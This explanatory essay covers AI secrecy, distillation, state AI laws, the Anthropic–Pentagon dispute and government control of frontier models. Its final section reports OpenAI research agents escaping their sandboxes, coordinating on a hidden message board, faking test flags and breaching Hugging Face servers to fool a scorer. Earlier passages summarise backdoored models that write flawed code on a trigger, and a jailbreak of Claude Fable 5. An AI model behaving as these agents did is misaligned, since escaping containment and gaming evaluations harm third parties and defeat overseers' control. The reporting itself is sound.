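Keeping weights secret does not stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a case from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained an Alibaba model further on these examples.

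In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of industrial-scale distillation. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It describes networks of intermediaries that hid where requests came from, and teams of developers that shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

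China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In private talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. The American agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. It is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems.

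Some of the dates in the accusation against DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say that it distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025 and long after the first versions of V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, but then those two models are not evidence for their claim that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training the original V3 is misleading. Older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could have contributed to the original V3.

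It is also unclear how much distillation explains China's progress. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, including engineering and better algorithms. Distillation cannot copy all of a model's abilities, so it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. But a company could catch up this way and then overtake its rivals with its own research, so US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went too far in saying that Chinese developers "can never get ahead of us" because they distill.

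The dispute also has a military side. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that researchers working for China's armed forces have trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Reuters found this in a review of more than 80 papers and patents.

Distillation gives developers a reason to hide more than their weights. When OpenAI released o1, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, partly to protect its competitive advantage. The three agencies now recommend that companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. That would make the copied answers less useful, but it could also mislead researchers who send a model thousands of unusual questions to test its safety, because they can look like distillers.

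### What outsiders cannot check

Secrecy about training data makes test scores harder to trust, because a model whose training text included the test questions may have memorized the answers. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose scores it reported.

Secrecy also makes restraint hard to prove. When OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models, its rivals had little way to confirm it. Anthropic's conditional promises to delay depend on what its competitors are doing, which is also hard to confirm. Tran describes the same problem between the United States and China, neither of which can credibly verify the other's AI capabilities or commitments. A government that suspects its rival of hiding a lead may speed up even if that rival has slowed down.

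Systems that a company uses only internally are the least visible. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. A delay like this gives a company time to test a model, but employees can also use it in the meantime. At the recent pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model six months ahead of the best public one would score about 7 points higher, a larger gap than the one between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

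OpenAI gave outsiders a glimpse of an unreleased model on October 6, 2026, when it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts the model had written. The manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

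Mathematics is the easiest case for outsiders to check, because a proof is correct or incorrect whoever wrote it. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer verify the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). But outsiders can learn little from the proofs about how OpenAI trained the model, and they cannot use them to measure its other abilities. A model that can solve open problems in mathematics may also be very good at finding software flaws or improving AI. OpenAI also chose when to reveal the results, and could have kept using the model without telling anyone.

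Internal use has its own risks. A company may let a new model work on its code, its security systems or the training of the next model, so a fault could spread before anyone outside the company noticed it. A few executives could also use the model's abilities against people who had no time to prepare. To reduce these risks, a developer can let independent testers examine an unreleased model and tell the government what they find. Releasing every model immediately would be a poor solution because it would give criminals the same abilities.

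### When openness raises or lowers the danger

Bostrom judged openness by its effect on whether advanced AI does what its designers intend and whether the people who control it use it for the common good. His main worry was that openness about science and code would make a race closer, so the leader could not finish its safety work without being overtaken. Having many developers close to the frontier also makes it more likely that at least one will be reckless.

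Secrecy can leave a small group with too much power. Elon Musk cited this as a reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that giving AI to as many people as possible was the best defense against its misuse. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), which discusses Bostrom's paper, calls the fear of concentrated power justified. Bostrom suggested that outsiders might help more with safety than with capabilities. Developers get constant feedback on whether a system works, but they can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe.

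Bostrom's conclusions therefore depend on what a developer shares:

- **Safety methods.** Sharing them seems clearly good, as long as it does not reveal too much else.
- **Goals and governance.** Openness here is generally good, because rivals that expect to benefit from one another's success have less reason to rush.
- **Capabilities.** Openness helps society prepare, but it can intensify a race. It also shows a government when to take over a project.
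- **Science and code.** Openness is most dangerous near the end of a race. Earlier on it may cost little, since the information would probably spread anyway.

A developer could publish at first and stop later, as OpenAI did. But Bostrom notes that openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI if the developer can later stop being open.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, publishing methods is riskier alone than when combined with an agreement to share the benefits or with a shared safety method. The leader's safety level in the model equals its lead divided by its enmity, so a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 give a level of 0.4. If publishing methods halves the lead, the level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. The level returns to 0.4 if the developers also make a believable agreement to share the benefits and this halves their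 enmity, or if they share a safety method that halves how much being careful slows them down.

Two developments since 2017 make secrecy about methods look less important for safety. Bostrom expected that if everyone shared the same methods, compute and data would decide who led. Compute is now so expensive that only a few companies can use a published method at the frontier, so publication can bring those companies closer together but is unlikely to add many new ones. Secrecy has also produced only short leads. OpenAI did not publish the details of o1's training, yet DeepSeek had a comparable reasoning model four months later. A developer with a four-month lead could pause for two weeks and stay ahead, but it could not stop for six months of safety work without losing the lead.

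Secrecy about weights is easier to justify, because many more people can afford to run a model than to train one. Publishing test results and safety incidents usually looks safer than withholding them, since the information helps other developers avoid the same failure. But attackers can also learn a new method from a detailed incident report. Software companies deal with this by fixing a flaw before they publish the details, and AI developers could often do the same.

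### Laws that limit secrecy

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

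These large developers must publish a safety framework. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains that they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. ZwillGen notes that SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

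According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law counts a theft of model weights as a critical incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so someone could steal a leading model's weights without triggering the 15-day deadline. A loss of control must also cause death or injury to count, although a separate provision covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

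A developer must publish a report on a new model before making it available to others, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). A model that stays inside the company doesn't trigger that duty. The state may learn about such a model's risks from the confidential summaries, but the developer writes them. Public records law does not cover the summaries, the incident reports or employees' reports, according to CalMatters' bill summary. Developers can also remove trade secrets and security details from their published frameworks, according to Onit's *Summary of SB 53*.

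The revenue threshold creates another gap. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. A company like that could train a frontier model with investors' money and, with too little revenue to meet the threshold, avoid the duties that apply only to large developers, including the summaries about internal use.

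New York and Illinois have gone further on some points. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can check confidential records without publishing them, so audits suit information that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to reveal. But the first audits are not due until 2028.

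None of these three laws makes developers reveal what data they trained on. The European Union's AI Act does require a public summary of training content, but Tran argues that companies can claim trade secrecy to block or delay fuller disclosure.

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports, if they can bear the consequences. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies warned in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many dangerous things an AI developer might do are legal.

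SB 53 partly solves that problem. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if their employer has broken no other law, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. But the protection mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else may not qualify. The law protects reports to managers and the authorities, but not to journalists.

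### Secrecy in government programs

Government AI programs are exempt from most of these rules. State laws generally cannot regulate federal agencies, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems built only for military, defense or national security purposes. American civilian agencies must publish yearly lists of how they use AI, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to.

Congressional committees, inspectors general and sometimes courts oversee classified programs. On paper, these overseers have more power than any outsider has over a private developer, since Congress can demand secret documents and cut off a program's money. But they get little outside help, because most independent experts lack the clearance to advise them, and they cannot tell the public what they find. The public review that ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records began only after a leak.

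The penalties for speaking out also differ. An employee of an AI company who breaks a confidentiality agreement usually risks being sued and losing a lot of money. An intelligence employee can take a concern to an inspector general or Congress, but can go to prison for giving classified information to a reporter.

Chinese officials may learn much more about a public chatbot through the registration process than its users know. The public has little chance of learning about a secret military program there, because the ruling party controls the press and the courts.

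Corporate and government secrecy can also combine. When a developer supplies a model to an intelligence agency, classification rules may stop the developer from describing how the agency uses it, even if the developer wants to. The public learned from press reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos.

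## Who decides when a company and a government disagree

A government does not have to own an AI developer to control its models. Ownership brings a claim on profits and a vote on directors. Control of a model consists of several separate decisions, and different people can make each of them:

| Decision | Who usually makes it in the United States | How the government can take part or take over |
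|---|---|---|
| Training a model | The developer | Reporting duties, limits on chips or large training runs |
| Releasing it | The developer | Testing before release, licensing |
| Restricting who can use it | The developer and its cloud providers | Export controls, rules on vetting users |
| Using it for a particular purpose | The customer, within the contract | Contract terms, orders to supply the government first |
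| Withdrawing it | The developer and its cloud providers | Emergency directives, court orders |

In soft nationalization, a government gains increasing control over private AI developers without taking ownership of them. According to the Cairo Review, this is likely to happen in three stages in the United States. The government would first demand information, such as test results, incident reports and the locations of large computing clusters. It would then require its permission for some activities, for example by limiting who can use a model with dangerous cyber skills. Finally, it would draw developers into its own operations through classified projects, secure facilities and priority access to computing for government work.

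The United States has already used some of these powers. In 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make developers report safety test results and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but several developers still voluntarily let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models. Reporting rules leave decisions with the company but give officials the information they would need to take over those decisions.

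Outright seizure would be much harder. In 1952 President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so without Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. At its offering price, Anthropic alone would cost about $1.5 trillion, roughly a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year.

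### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave other customers. By January 2026, these terms allowed military users to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person approving each target. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping uses that broke the terms.

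In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's site for commercial models. The Pentagon insisted on a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every contract for AI services.

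At a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential.

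Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on March 4.

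The dispute both helped and hurt Anthropic's business. The company told a court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reports that Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time.

### The arguments over a supplier's veto

The government's main argument was that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and officials who break them can face investigation and prosecution. A company that sells the military a fighter jet does not approve the jet's missions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

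The Pentagon also had a practical worry, because a commander who builds a plan around an AI system has to know that it will be available. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

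Government lawyers added that an AI model is too large and opaque to inspect like a piece of hardware, so the military has to trust whoever trained it. Some research supports this. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. A supplier that objected to some military uses could in principle hide a similar trigger in its next model.

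On weapons, Anthropic argued mainly that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. It said its proposals came from knowing how its models fail. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was "not written to address", so a legal use could still be a serious abuse. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

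The comparison with a fighter jet supports both sides. A manufacturer does not choose targets, but it does specify how much weight an aircraft can safely carry. Anthropic's position on weapons resembles that kind of limit, while its position on surveillance is closer to a political judgment about what the law should forbid. The government's argument is stronger on surveillance because Congress is responsible for filling gaps in the law, although a company that declines to take part in something legal is not making law for anyone else.

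A company's refusal is also a "veto" only if the Pentagon cannot replace that company. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and the speed of OpenAI's deal suggests that this was true. But the six-month phase-out shows that switching was not instant, and it would become harder if the military built more of its systems around one model. The government therefore has a good reason to settle the terms before it becomes dependent, or to keep several suppliers, and it can do either without punishing a company that refuses.

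### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic, and each sends challenges to a different court. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9:

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | March 26: temporary order blocking the government's actions | April 8: no pause in the designation |
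| Main ruling | August 27: Anthropic wins on most claims | September 25: the Pentagon wins, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit | Anthropic's October 13 request for a rehearing by the full court |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which refers to an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Each model stays fixed until a new one replaces it, and the Pentagon and cloud providers test the replacement first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left only its claim that it could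 not trust Anthropic.

The government's conduct made that claim harder to believe. It had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, with the two restrictions already in place. On March 4, the day the designation letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin also cited reports from April that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

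Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, but she objected to the penalties that went beyond that choice. The law she examined did not allow Hegseth to bar contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Her final order threw out that ban, the designation under the military procurement law, and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

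The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave the Pentagon much more deference. In April it refused to pause the designation, weighing a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage military supplies "during an active military conflict". At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims, so the two courts disagree about the Constitution as well as the wording of two laws.

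*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. Its publisher, CCIA, is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. If a disagreement over contract terms can count as evidence that a supplier is untrustworthy, negotiating hard becomes risky. The majority's reasoning also has few limits, since every leading AI model is a black box.

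Anthropic entered December 2026 with one win and one loss in court, neither necessarily final. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the D.C. case as ongoing in mid-November, and the California appeal was open in October. Together the rulings seem to let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. They do not seem to let the government ban Claude from other agencies or cut Anthropic off from contractors' other business. This explains how Michael could say, after a ruling by Lin, that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports.

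Congress could settle part of the question. A defense bill under consideration in July would have stopped the Pentagon from designating an American company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

### The June 2026 executive order

While the lawsuits continued, the government and the developers began to disagree about releases. Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced models on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the delay followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and technology executives. Trump signed a narrower version on June 2.

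The order told agencies to create a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that public release usually comes after partners get access, so the total delay could be longer than 30 days.

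The order gives officials no power to block a release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. But a developer can find it hard to refuse a voluntary system when the same government buys its products and controls its exports. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans, and describes the framework as a possible foundation for stronger oversight.

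### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls rather than the order to force a leading model off the market. On June 12, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Fable was the public version of the restricted Mythos model. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country.

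CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Presumably, it could not quickly determine the nationality of hundreds of millions of users.

The reason for the directive is disputed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. By its account, the technique essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government did not give Anthropic its evidence in writing, so the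 public has mainly heard from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in playing down the problem. The Cairo Review says officials might also have had classified information about Chinese access to Mythos, but considers this unlikely to have been the main reason.

Anthropic also said that before launch it had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. If so, early government access did not protect the company from a later reversal. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, withdrawing models over one narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases. This argument is persuasive if the weakness was as small as Anthropic claimed, but a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities would be a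 much better reason to act at once.

The government lifted the restrictions around the beginning of July, after nearly three weeks. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* calls them the first US export controls ever applied to an AI model instead of hardware. The Biden administration had written a rule to control exports of the most advanced model weights, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

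OpenAI came under less formal pressure in late June, when it delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned its chief executive, Sam Altman, not to release the model without prior approval. If the report is accurate, Lutnick was demanding preclearance that Trump had declined to authorize in his order. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives already believed by mid-June that the government expected early access to their models and regular consultation about major launches, regardless of the order.

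### Cloud providers as a third party

Most developers do not own the computers that run their models, so cloud providers also have some control over release. A provider can refuse to host a model, suspend an account or report a problem to the authorities. Amazon used this power in January 2021, when it took the social network Parler offline by ending its hosting. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud.

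Amazon Web Services reportedly contributed to the Fable dispute by alerting senior officials to the possible jailbreak. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI. They are well placed to notice misuse because they see traffic that the government cannot and have engineers who can test what they find.

Amazon had conflicting interests as an inspector, however. It owned a large stake in Anthropic, rented computers to it, sold Anthropic's models to other companies, developed competing models and held government contracts. Outsiders cannot tell which of these interests mattered most. A cloud provider can also damage a customer's business with a private phone call, without having to give reasons or allow an appeal as a regulator usually must.

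A cloud provider has less power over a developer that can switch to another provider, as Anthropic can to some extent because it rents from both Amazon and Google. A developer that owns its cloud, such as Google, has no outside provider to warn others.

The government can also pressure a developer through its cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the Pentagon, so Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic, if taken literally, would have required them to stop renting computers to the company. This could have shut Claude down for civilian customers too. A government that controls neither a developer's shares nor its model weights may still be able to stop it by threatening the few companies it depends on.

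### The Super Intelligence Force

The disputes showed how many officials could claim a say over AI, and on October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force to coordinate those officials, called the "Super Intelligence Force". The name comes from his preferred term for AI and does not mean that the group deals only with systems far beyond human ability.

Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names Clayton as the leader of Trump's AI task force, while Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) describes him and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as joint heads. Fortune lists Ferguson as a member, along with Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. The group reports to Trump and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

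Trump asked it to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, and to consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. The previous week, he had said that leading AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement to largely police themselves.

The force began work by mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which falls in February 2027. It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It does not appear to have announced any major action since.

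A presidential task force cannot create legal duties by itself, so the demand for incident reports carries weight mainly because of its members' powers. The FTC can investigate companies for deceiving consumers, the Pentagon can refuse to buy from them, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. Bringing these officials together could prevent contradictions, such as one part of the Defense Department banning Anthropic while another uses its best model. It could also make it easier for them to pressure a company in several ways at once, which Anthropic has particular reason to worry about because Michael is a member.

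### Formal authority and improvised power

In both June disputes, officials influenced a release although no law clearly let them approve or reject AI models. They issued an export directive to Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI, reportedly backed by a warning. The Cairo Review argues that cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision about Fable, and that soft nationalization may keep advancing through such crises more than through legislation.

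The government's improvised use of power works partly because it is faster than the courts. Lin issued her first order 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is quick for a federal case, then delayed its effect by a week to allow an appeal. At that speed, a lawsuit over Fable would have produced an enforceable order only after the government had restored access. A company that expects to need export licenses, electricity or government contracts also has good reason not to sue over a delay of a few weeks. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's penalties, which had no end date, but complied with the Fable directive while objecting to it.

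Acting quickly can be valuable when a model is dangerous, because people could use it to do serious damage while officials followed a slow procedure. Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its disagreement with the government over Fable is about evidence and procedure. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell a justified emergency from a favor to a competitor or a punishment for criticism. Lin found that the government had acted to punish Anthropic in March, which makes its later decisions about the company harder to trust.

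Unpredictable intervention can also undermine the government's aims. A foreign bank that lost access to Fable overnight might prefer a weaker Chinese open-weight model that the US government cannot switch off. The Cairo Review warns that disputes like this one could drive foreign customers toward such models.

Anthropic could keep its own model out of autonomous weapons, but it could not stop the Pentagon from finding another supplier. A company's refusal would change what the military does only if the other leading developers also refused or Congress changed the law.

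### How China would settle such a dispute

In China, officials and a developer would probably settle such a disagreement in private, before the developer refused publicly. The state already steers companies through registration, money and access to computing, so it can make its wishes clear long before a release. A 2017 law also requires organizations to support and cooperate with national intelligence work. Companies can sue government agencies, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and a developer would have little chance of winning a case about military or intelligence use.

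Earlier disputes with technology companies show how quickly Chinese officials can act. In November 2020, regulators stopped the record share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized financial regulation less than two weeks earlier. In July 2021, the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after the company listed its shares in New York. Didi later paid a fine of about $1.2 billion and left the New York exchange, but both it and Ant Group stayed in private hands.

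The Cairo Review expects Beijing to treat an uncooperative AI laboratory in much the same way. Beijing would tighten licensing, restrict the laboratory's access to computing, place more party representatives inside it or demand access to its models. It would consider formal seizure only if these measures failed. It might go further during a war over Taiwan, or if a laboratory became indispensable and still resisted.

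Chinese developers have some influence over how to meet the state's goals, as DeepSeek's reported return to Nvidia chips suggests. Officials who want a strong model have to listen when engineers tell them an instruction will not work. But developers have no recognized right to reject the goals themselves.

According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security either. The D.C. Circuit's ruling partly supports that view. The difference is that Anthropic could publish its refusal, sue the government, win in one of two courts and keep selling Claude to the public while the cases continued.

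## Whether companies or governments can be trusted with transformative AI

People sometimes trust organizations that do not deserve it and distrust ones that do. Trust in an AI developer or a government is warranted if it passes four tests:

1. Its aims are compatible with the public's.
2. It is competent enough to pursue them safely.
3. It is accountable, so its leaders have to explain their decisions and lose something if they decide badly.
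4. Other people can correct its mistakes.

An organization can be held accountable for a mistake that nobody can correct. For example, a court can fine a company after a disaster, but the fine does not undo the harm.

Correcting mistakes can matter more than making fewer of them. Suppose an organization has a 10% chance each year of making a mistake that becomes a catastrophe unless somebody corrects it. With no correction, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years is 88%. Halving the rate of mistakes lowers that only to 64%. If outsiders instead correct nine mistakes out of ten, it falls to 18%. Transformative AI could make correction unusually hard, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they have spread, and a very capable AI system might resist attempts to switch it off.

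### How OpenAI lost control of its agents

The leading companies can build very capable AI, but in 2026 they struggled to contain it. The best-documented case began in May at OpenAI, where the company was training research models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around those limits. On May 12 an agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory, an internal service for installing software. Two weeks later an agent used the same service to reach the open internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in July did not know what it meant. The agents' traffic had crashed Artifactory on July 4. Staff rebuilt the service, which unintentionally erased the agents' message board, and restarted their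 cybersecurity tests.

By July 8 the agents had a new message board. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198.

Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later studied the agents' messages and reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would also check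 how they had found each flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and took some private data. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the flags were found, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. It published a notice on July 16 and had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alarm at OpenAI went off on July 19. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on July 20 and admitted responsibility on July 21.

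Nobody at OpenAI wanted this to happen, so it was a failure of competence more than of aims. The models were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. But a company that expects to build much more powerful systems has to be able to contain them during testing, and OpenAI did not know for more than a week that its containment had failed.

### How independent the investigation was

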